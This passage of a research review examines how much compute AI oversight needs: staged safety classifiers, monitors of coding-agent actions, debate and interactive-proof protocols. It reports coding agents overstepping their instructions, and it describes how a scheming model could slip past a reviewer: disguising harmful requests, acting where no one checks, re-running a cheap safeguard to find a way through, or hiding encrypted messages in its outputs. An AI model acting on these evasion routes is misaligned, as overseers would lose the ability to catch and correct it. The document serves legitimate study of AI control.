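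The staged arrangement in the last row needs little compute because the full check runs only on the few actions the screen flags, but it can't catch harmful actions the screen misses. If the screen flags 90% of harmful actions and the full check recognises 95% of those, together they catch about 86%. Running the full check on every action might catch 95%, at an overhead of 500%. False alarms also add to the overhead, since nearly all flagged actions are harmless when harm is rare. If the screen flagged 10% of actions instead of 2%, the total overhead would rise from 11% to 51%.

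Scalable oversight means judging a model's actions in a way that still works when the model is very capable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the central difficulty is limited budgets. He thinks a model that takes a great many actions, each of which people could understand given enough time, is a more important case than actions too subtle for any human to understand, which researchers often use to motivate scalable oversight. If a model takes 100,000 actions a day and a proper review takes an hour, reviewing them all would occupy 12,500 people working eight-hour days. Better techniques raise the quality of oversight that a developer can get for a given price.

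Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. A developer who spent a whole project's budget on examining one dangerous action by such a model would probably understand it. But the budget has to cover all the model's actions, and each action's share may be too small. An overseer that can judge enough actions may still be too slow, leaving agents idle while they wait for approval.

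The right amount of compute per judgement also depends on how much a model learns from each judgement during training. If larger models need fewer judgements, a developer could use far more compute on each one. A commenter cited evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples in reinforcement learning, though that evidence came from a setting with several agents.

Another commenter asked what it could mean to understand a single action, such as a maze-solving AI's left turn, apart from the plan it belongs to. A reply gave the example of an agent that fixes a bug. The reviewer can read the request, the tests and everything the agent did, and has to judge how good the change is and whether it does harm, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix. A third commenter agreed with Shlegeris but said that part of the problem isn't purely about quantity, namely obfuscated arguments, whose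 flaws are hidden so well that neither side of a debate can find them.

### What classifiers add to the cost of a chatbot

The AI company Anthropic has published cost figures for one deployed safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. These models monitor conversations with its Claude chatbots and block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the first version's overhead as 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic's researchers made such estimates. They took 1,000 random exchanges from real traffic, counted the tokens each classifier would read and write, and multiplied those counts by Anthropic's public prices for models of that size. The result is a ratio of prices, which may not exactly match the ratio of computation.

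The newer version has an overhead of only about 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare the steps that led to it:

| System | Compute relative to first version | Serious weaknesses found | Red-team attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
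| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading each answer together with its question makes the classifier harder to evade, but it takes more compute because a larger model now processes the answers. In the third system, a classifier that uses about a third as much compute screens everything and passes roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. The total is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier now accounts for 77% of that total. Newer models and software also contributed a good deal to the saving.

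The last system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes while it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with four billion parameters would take about eight billion. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which accounts for almost all of the remaining compute.

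Combining a probe with an external classifier can also improve detection, because the two agree less about which exchanges are harmful than two external classifiers do. On a test set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe and the larger classifier together did better than the two external classifiers together. But Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same test set, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

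The red-team results are encouraging but rest on small numbers. A serious weakness means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Even if the last system were no better than the single classifier in the second row, there would be a nearly 50% chance of testers finding at most one such weakness in 198,000 attempts. The systems also protected different chatbots, and the rules for paying testers changed between rounds. Experts outside the paid programme found attacks on the third system that worked across all the questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

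OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar staged design, in which small, fast classifiers pick out conversations on sensitive subjects and a reasoning model reviews them. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute, or about 19% of the compute used for everything else. OpenAI often starts with stricter policies and more checking, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

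These safeguards are exposed to diagonalisation because their overheads are so far below 100%. At an overhead of 1%, a model that had the safeguard's code could run it about 100 times with the compute it uses for one answer. Red-teaming can't rule out a strategy that exploits this. The weakness rates are averages over the attacks that particular people tried. Neither they nor the detection rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their coding agents measure what share of all low-compute strategies a safeguard would stop. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that a model given enough attempts could produce harmful training data that passed a safety screen.

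### Checking what coding agents do

Coding agents run commands and change files, so a monitor meant to prevent damage has to finish before the action takes effect. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many actions skip the monitor, including reading files and editing those inside the project, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. For most other actions, a classifier gives a one-token verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the same classifier reviews the action again, this time reasoning step by step. The second review can reuse nearly all the computation from reading the case the first time.

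The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, while the full process blocked only 0.4%. Anthropic used the extra reasoning in the second look to remove false alarms, but this also let through some dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

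In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the agent's action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The classifier did worse on these cases when it could also read the agent's explanations and the output of its commands.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a restricted environment (a sandbox) and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that gives or refuses this approval. In the paper's illustration of its use inside OpenAI, the second agent reviews 720 of 10,000 actions and denies seven. If each review took as much compute as the action it checked, the overhead would be 7.2%.

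The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped, and 99.3% of those in which planted text had made it run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer isn't a defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. The overhead is low because the reviewer skips the other 9,280 actions, but a scheming model would have the most freedom in those.

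Human approval is a weak alternative when there are many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have paid less attention than people with more to lose.

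Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Some of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. A few relevant facts seem to have helped this monitor more than extra reasoning.

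### What a monitor gains from more compute

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of compute more directly by giving OpenAI's automated code reviewer different reasoning budgets and counting how many known bugs it found. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the tokens the coding agent had used to write the code. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. Writing correct code often takes a broad search, but showing that a proposed change is wrong may take only a few well-chosen checks.

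The results are less reassuring for oversight of AI than for checking people's work, because the detection rate fell faster on the agent's code than on human code as the budget shrank. The agent and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. The test also contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't measure how many bugs of other kinds the reviewer would miss at any budget.

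A monitor also needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to report findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of being correct and would then save an hour. Checking it takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. Its expected value is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. If a correct finding would instead prevent 1,000 hours of damage, its expected value is about 100 hours. A monitor that guards against disasters should therefore report findings at a much lower probability than a tool programmers use every day, and the overseer has to plan for the extra false alarms.

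In their work on monitorability, Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor predicts a stronger agent's behaviour better when it reasons for longer. The extra reasoning helps more if the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought.

More compute can also make a language model harder to manipulate, which matters if it serves as a monitor. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked on each problem while an attacker tried to make them fail. The models had no special training against these attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer.

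Attackers seeking help with wrongdoing, however, could sometimes word a request so that answering it wasn't clearly against the rules, and then more reasoning didn't reliably help. Human graders often disagreed about such cases. Extra compute can help a monitor apply a rule without resolving what an ambiguous rule should mean.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer, as long as attackers can't see the reasoning. If attackers can see it, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. One likely explanation is that each extra step is another place where harmful content can appear. This is probably a smaller problem for a monitor, whose reasoning can usually stay private.

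*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute helps most when a model is already robust. It proposes that the benefit grows as the components of the attacked data become more similar to the model's training data. If so, giving a monitor more compute helps least against unfamiliar strategies, and a guarantee for a whole class of strategies would have to cover those too.

### When the overseer is less capable

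An overseer may also have to watch a model that is more capable than itself. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having language models play four games, in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini from escaping oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and voting. The villagers are the Guards.
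- In Debate, the Guard is a judge who has to decide which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault that the Houdini has inserted.
- In Wargames, the Guard tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping, while a third model narrates what happens.

Each model received one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. If the scores are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

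1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Houdini 400 points ahead wins ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines relating the game scores to these general scores. Their model allows for a minimum ability below which a player is hopeless and a maximum beyond which more ability makes no difference.

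In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia they were better at both, with larger gains for Guards. Houdinis gained more than Guards only in Backdoor Code, mainly because stronger models produced working backdoors more often, and those backdoors were no harder to spot than the ones weaker models made.

Nested oversight might bridge a large gap in capability. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Suppose that every additional point of general capability adds one point to both game scores, and that a Guard is A points ahead of an equally capable Houdini. If the total gap in general capability is D points and there are n equal steps, all of them succeed with probability

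(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n)

With a gap of D = 1,500 points and a Guard advantage of A = 1,000, a single step succeeds about 5% of the time, but nine steps succeed about 93% of the time. If the Guard has no advantage and the gap is 400 points, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Nesting helps when the game favours the Guard enough to make the smaller steps fairly safe.

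Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the success rate across a 400-point gap with the best number of steps. It was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so the Debate figure is less impressive than it looks. Even a 90% success rate might not be enough if developers repeat the process for each new generation of models, because the chance that every attempt has succeeded falls below one half after seven generations.

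These estimates are rough. The general scores of the 14 models spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so the success rates at a gap of 400 are extrapolations. The Houdinis were deceptive because they were instructed to be, and a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but a failure at one step could make failure at the next more likely.

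Elo scores don't convert into compute either. A newer model can score higher than an older one that takes more computation to run, and voters may reward a pleasant style as well as ability. Engels and colleagues didn't test how a Guard's success changes with the amount of compute it uses. In Backdoor Code, for example, each Guard made five independent judgements and went with the majority, so the results don't show whether a weaker Guard could close a 400-point gap by making 50 judgements or by reasoning ten times as long.

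Researchers disagree about whether small monitors can keep up with the models they watch. Brown (2025) gave the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* on behalf of Stephen McAleer and pointed out where the two disagreed. McAleer argues that alignment methods must scale with the compute used for reinforcement learning, because models will eventually outsmart simpler models that monitor them. He also argues that a little alignment training at the end wouldn't be enough, since a model might recognise those tasks and behave differently elsewhere.

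McAleer proposes using large amounts of compute to train a monitor against a model that tries to fool it. The training needs cases with known answers, and Brown cautions that the monitor may be less reliable on cases where the answer isn't known. Brown shares some of the concern about small monitors but thinks they may still be able to watch more capable models, because monitoring is easier than the work being monitored.

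## Can an overseer get by with less compute than the system it checks?

In the diagonal argument, a predictor works alone and sees only what its opponent has already done. An overseer of an AI system may also be able to examine the computation behind an action, or refuse to accept the action until the system has argued for it. Either option can greatly reduce the overseer's own work, but much of that work still has to be done elsewhere.

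### A smarter overseer can still miss things

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an overseer can be more capable than a system and still fail to judge the system's actions, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) calls this the informed oversight problem. In its example, a system trained to write original novels might copy an existing novel and disguise it with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search wouldn't find the original, though a person comparing the two books would notice the copying.

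Suppose the library holds a million novels. The system needs only one of them to copy from, but an overseer that sees only the finished text may have to compare it with all million, and a cleverer overseer couldn't reduce that number much. If the overseer also has a record of the 20 books the system opened, it needs only 20 comparisons.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a general difficulty with having an overseer reward a system's outputs according to the overseer's estimate of their value. This works only if the system has no relevant information that the overseer lacks, and even a system weaker than the overseer may have computed something the overseer hasn't. For example, a system might solve a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and output only a few numbers from its solution. The overseer can also solve the puzzle, but its solution probably differs, so it can't tell whether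 the system's numbers belong to a complete solution.

In another example from Taylor and colleagues, a system that draws cats hides encrypted messages in the least significant bits of its pictures, which should look random anyway. An overseer without the private key can't distinguish these pictures from ones without messages, however clever it is. But if the overseer could watch the system choose those bits, it could see whether the system generated them at random or by encrypting a message.

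### The price of looking inside

A complete record of a computation has as many steps as the computation, so reading all of it takes about as much work as running the system. The overseer saves compute only if it knows which parts to read. It also has to understand them, which according to Arbital requires some knowledge of how the system reasons internally.

Some of the information a system uses may not appear in the record of a single action. A model may act on patterns it learned from a huge number of training examples. The overseer could study the same examples but might not notice the same patterns. Christiano has suggested that an overseer needs to learn only which facts the model has learned, rather than understand everything the model does, though that may still be a lot to learn.

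In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders tries to let the overseer read very little by making penalties larger as detection becomes less likely. If the overseer compares a text with 1,000 books chosen at random from a million, it catches a copy 0.1% of the time. If copying earns one extra point of reward, a penalty of 2,000 points gives copying an expected value of about −1. The overseer could sample random locations in the system's memory in the same way.

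This works only if the system understands a penalty it may never have experienced. Saunders also describes side effects. A system that might copy by accident has an incentive to write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, because so many books already discuss Shakespeare. And if it's unsure whether an action is forbidden, it has an incentive to choose actions whose faults would be hard to detect.

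### Can such an overseer compete?

An overseer that understands everything relevant in a model will probably take more compute to run than the simple scoring rules that other developers use. When a critic raised this, Christiano replied that the extra compute is acceptable if the overseer scores few enough actions. An overseer that uses ten times as much compute as the model should score fewer than one action in ten. If it scores one in 100, it adds 0.01 × 10, or 10%, to the model's compute.

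The critic doubted that a model trained this way would keep up with one that gets a score for every action. The model also has to learn what the overseer will approve of. It can easily imitate a simple scoring rule internally, but not an overseer ten times its size. It might have to use much of its capacity to predict the overseer, and so consider fewer possible actions.

An overseer with less compute than the model also has a competitive disadvantage. If it rewards only actions whose benefits it can foresee, the model isn't rewarded for using knowledge that the overseer lacks. The developer could reward results instead, for example by giving a high score whenever a network seems to have escaped attack, but then the model may learn to fool the attack detector. Christiano therefore thinks a developer can't have both safety and competitive performance unless informed oversight works. The exchange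 didn't settle how much compute that would take.

### Checking and finding

The overseer can also have the system do most of the computation. For example, an overseer that couldn't factor the product of two large primes can check the factors with a single multiplication if the system provides them.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers have short proofs that such a program can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P with tasks that people can demonstrate to an AI system, and NP with tasks that people can't perform but can judge, such as a robot's backflip.

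Many claims have no short proof of this kind. Suppose a system claims that a certain move wins a game of Go. The opponent may have hundreds of possible replies, each leading to hundreds more, so a complete proof could be far too long to write down. An overseer can sometimes still check such a claim by asking questions.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The verifier should accept true statements and should reject false ones with high probability, however the prover behaves.

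Suppose a prover claims to know the sum of a formula over all ways of setting 30 variables to 0 or 1, which is about a billion terms. If the formula is a polynomial of low degree, the verifier can check the claim like this:

1. Ask for the sum as a function of the first variable alone, with the other 29 still summed over.
2. Check that this function's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
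3. Set the first variable to a large random number, and ask the prover to justify the function's value there by the same method.
4. After 30 rounds, when no variables are left, evaluate the formula once.

A prover with a false total has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the false polynomial's value at the random number is almost certainly false too. The prover must then defend that value in the next round, and the verifier catches the false claim at the last step. This takes 30 rounds instead of a billion additions.

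Adi Shamir used algebra of this sort to prove that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier can settle every problem in PSPACE, which limits memory but not time. This is compatible with Pérez-Acle's lower bound, under which a checker needs about T steps to tell whether a program will do something forbidden within T steps, because that bound applies to a checker working alone. A verifier with a prover can do much less work because the prover runs the program. To contradict the verdict, the program would have to run the prover too, which it doesn't have time to do.

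*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why AI overseers can't simply adopt these proofs. The theorems need a precise mathematical definition of the task, and they can fail when a computation consults a black box, such as a person's judgement. In the example, the verifier evaluates the formula at large random numbers. If part of the formula is a person's opinion of whether a contract clause is fair, that part has no value when a variable is set to 417,203.

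### Debate

Irving and colleagues replace the single prover with two players who argue against each other in front of a judge. Each player tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false statements.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). The fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10¹⁵ steps. In a debate, Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they repeat this until, after about 100 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and check whether that number is prime.

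In general, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that a debate between two optimal players gives the right answer. The proof uses the fact that every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to asking which player can force a win in some game with a polynomial number of moves. The debaters play that game, and the judge only has to apply the rules at the end to determine the winner.

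The judge can even skip most of what the players write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge must read. If a circuit with a trillion gates can answer the question, 43 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's 40-bit pointer, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. The paper also proves that a judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

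Alice still has to compute and write a trillion values, and Bob has to find the error. Both players have unlimited compute in these theorems. If the overseer includes Bob, it may need a lot of compute even when the judge needs little.

### What complexity classes leave out

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) applies the same kind of analysis to other ways of training AI systems. It treats the human trainer as a polynomial-time program that can consult the models. A proposal reaches a complexity class if the trainer has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer every problem in that class correctly.

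By this measure, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Market making, in which one model predicts a person's opinion and another produces arguments that change the prediction, reaches all problems solvable in exponential time. Amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult that model, reaches the same problems, as a commenter showed and Hubinger agreed. If the person can also follow pointers into texts too long to read in full, market making and amplification both reach every problem that a program can solve.

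The person can trust the answer only because the model is optimal. These results don't show that the person could recognise a wrong answer. Hubinger notes that without optimal play, debate can solve only problems in NP, whose solutions the judge could check anyway.

A commenter objected that optimal models under these proposals would solve problems outside P, assuming P doesn't contain PSPACE, and that nobody can build a machine that does this in practice. Real models therefore won't be optimal, so safety arguments about optimal models don't establish that real ones are safe. Hubinger accepted that the arguments don't automatically carry over, and concluded that researchers need guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal. Another commenter thought results about optimal models were still useful, because a learning algorithm that provably works with unlimited resources deserves more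 trust than one that doesn't.

Commenters also objected that complexity classes describe only how work grows with the size of a problem, while people and computers have fixed limits. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is very hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though multiplication is in P. Knowing that a problem is in P also doesn't help anyone find the algorithm. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but somebody has to find the proof before writing it.

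One reply was that P is useful because it picks out the problems whose difficulty grows at a manageable rate. Another was that the proofs are analogies that illustrate how a method might extend a person's abilities, which is how Irving and colleagues describe their own theorem. One commenter argued that the debate theorem, read as an analogy, is more convincing than most of Hubinger's. Its proof narrows a disagreement down to one point, which is also how a debate should work in practice, whereas Hubinger's proofs have the person simulate a computer one step at a time.

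### Players with limited compute

Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) doesn't assume that the players have unlimited compute. It covers any task that takes T steps, some of which may require a person's judgement. One player writes out all T steps. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of a player that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for the player to keep up a lie.

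For a task of T steps, an honest player needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even if its opponent has unlimited compute. The judge needs a constant number of human judgements and on the order of l log T steps, where l is the length of a question to a person. For a task of a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the judge's work hardly depends on the length of the task.

The theorem applies only if a person could have checked the whole argument, given enough time, and if the players predict human judgements accurately. It doesn't cover conclusions that an AI system reaches in a way nobody could write out for a person to follow.

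People also disagree with each other, so a second theorem covers judgements that vary at random. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one for flawed methods. It estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the other player objects, the judge asks raters and checks whether the share who agree is close to three quarters.

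The number of judgements is then of order K², where K measures how strongly the final result depends on small shifts in people's answers. It doesn't grow with T if K stays fixed, but it can still be large. In the paper's description of the method, the judge asks the disputed question 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 times. For K = 1, that is about 20 million answers to one question. The designers didn't try to make this number small, and a practical version would surely use fewer. Still, knowing only that the number is constant tells us little about how much judging a real debate would require.

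The second player uses about as much compute as the first, so an overseer that includes it has an overhead of roughly 100%. Irving and colleagues would avoid this overhead after training by taking the trained model's answer without a debate, though the answer then goes unchecked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the second player and leave out only the human raters, accepting an answer unless the second player objects.

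### Flaws that neither side can find

Debates in which the players split a claim into smaller and smaller parts can fail even if the honest player knows its opponent is wrong. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast test which shows that x isn't prime, so he knows at least one of her claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and without finding one he can't tell which claim to attack.

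This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice lies here with almost no effort, although Irving and colleagues had hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments also arose unprompted in earlier experiments. Doubly-efficient debate avoids them only by requiring the complete argument, which here would mean a separate line for every possible factor.

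In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true, but doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice then picks a part to divide further. If she correctly says whether one of Bob's estimates is too high or too low, she earns points in proportion to his error. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

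If exactly one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true and still say the whole claim is false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, so she earns very little.

But Bob could give the same estimates if all ten parts were true, and an honest Alice would earn just as little. The method can't distinguish these cases, so it guarantees a win for an honest prover only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if giving every part an error rate of at most ε makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. When a conclusion needs all ten parts, ρ is 10. If two thirds of studies say that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies say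 so, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

An honest estimator can still beat a false argument that isn't stable. The method therefore errs on the side of safety and rejects some sound arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical proofs, where one bad step invalidates the whole argument. An early version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error.

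The judge's work is small, with one human judgement at the end of each debate. An honest prover only has to answer every part correctly. The estimator has the hardest job. If each claim has q parts and the debate has d rounds, it may have to run the prover's strategy up to about

q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η²

times, where n is the length of the question and η is how much a dishonest prover can still gain. To guarantee that trained provers answer correctly at least 95% of the time, η has to be 0.01/ρᵈ⁺¹. With q = 5, d = 10 and ρ = 2, the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁷ runs for every bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. The full argument has only about ten million parts at its lowest level.

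For deeper arguments, the bound grows roughly like ρ²ᵈ and the full argument like qᵈ, so the estimator has an advantage only if ρ is below √q and the argument is extremely long. The bound comes from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less. But the proof only shows that a good estimator of this size exists, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run their construction because it needs the true answers.

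### One prover instead of two

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of which is truthful. They return to a single prover and ask when it can convince a verifier if the computation relies on human judgement. They cite a proof that this can't work for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

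Checking a random sample works when changing a small share of the judgements would not change the result. Suppose a system reports 10,000 human judgements, and changing up to 1% of them never affects the conclusion. To get a false conclusion accepted, the system has to misreport more than 100 judgements. A verifier that checks 300 at random catches at least one of these about 95% of the time. The system has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, since otherwise it could adjust them.

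In the table, T is the number of steps in the task, and ε is the share of judgements that can change without affecting the result. The table omits constant factors and some logarithmic factors.

| Method | Judge's work | Honest player's work | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Polynomial | Unlimited | Both players are optimal |
| Doubly-efficient debate | l log T steps, a few human judgements | T log T steps | A person could check the full argument, and judgements don't vary |
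| The same with varying judgements | K² + l log T steps, K² judgements | K²·T log T steps | Small shifts in people's answers have limited effects |
| Prover–estimator debate | One human judgement per debate | Prover answers every part; estimator makes up to q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η² runs of the prover's strategy | The prover can give a stable argument |
| Single prover | n + 1/ε steps, 1/ε judgements | Polynomial | The result survives a share ε of changed judgements, and the prover can't break cryptography |

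In the last row, the overseer really can use less compute than the system it checks, because the system is the prover and there is no second player. The figures are for the fastest method that relies on this kind of robustness. Chen and colleagues also give slower methods that are safe even against provers with unlimited compute.

### Harm without a short proof

Overseers often need to know whether any one of 10,000 actions was harmful. Stable arguments and robust computations both exclude this question, because changing a single answer from "no" to "yes" changes the conclusion. If only one action was harmful, a verifier that checks 300 random actions would find it only 3% of the time.

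Debate can do better if a rival finds the harmful action, because the rival can then point it out to the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a coding system whose rival reviews a large change to a program. The rival claims that one function fails, and the two sides narrow the dispute to which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

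If the rival finds nothing, the judge has no comparable proof that the change is safe. A commenter on Arbital's page points out that a system can show its Sudoku numbers are good by revealing the full solution, but with the cat pictures there can be a short proof that a picture is bad and none that it's good. The commenter asks how an overseer can obtain the arguments against an action. Debate rewards a rival for finding them, but the rival's failure to find any is reassuring only if it has enough compute and skill to find those that exist.

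A rival might suspect that a picture contains a message but be unable to prove it without the key. If the rival could read the system's computation, it could point to the step that encrypted the message, and the judge would have to check only that step. For a neural network, someone would first have to work out which part of the computation does the encrypting.
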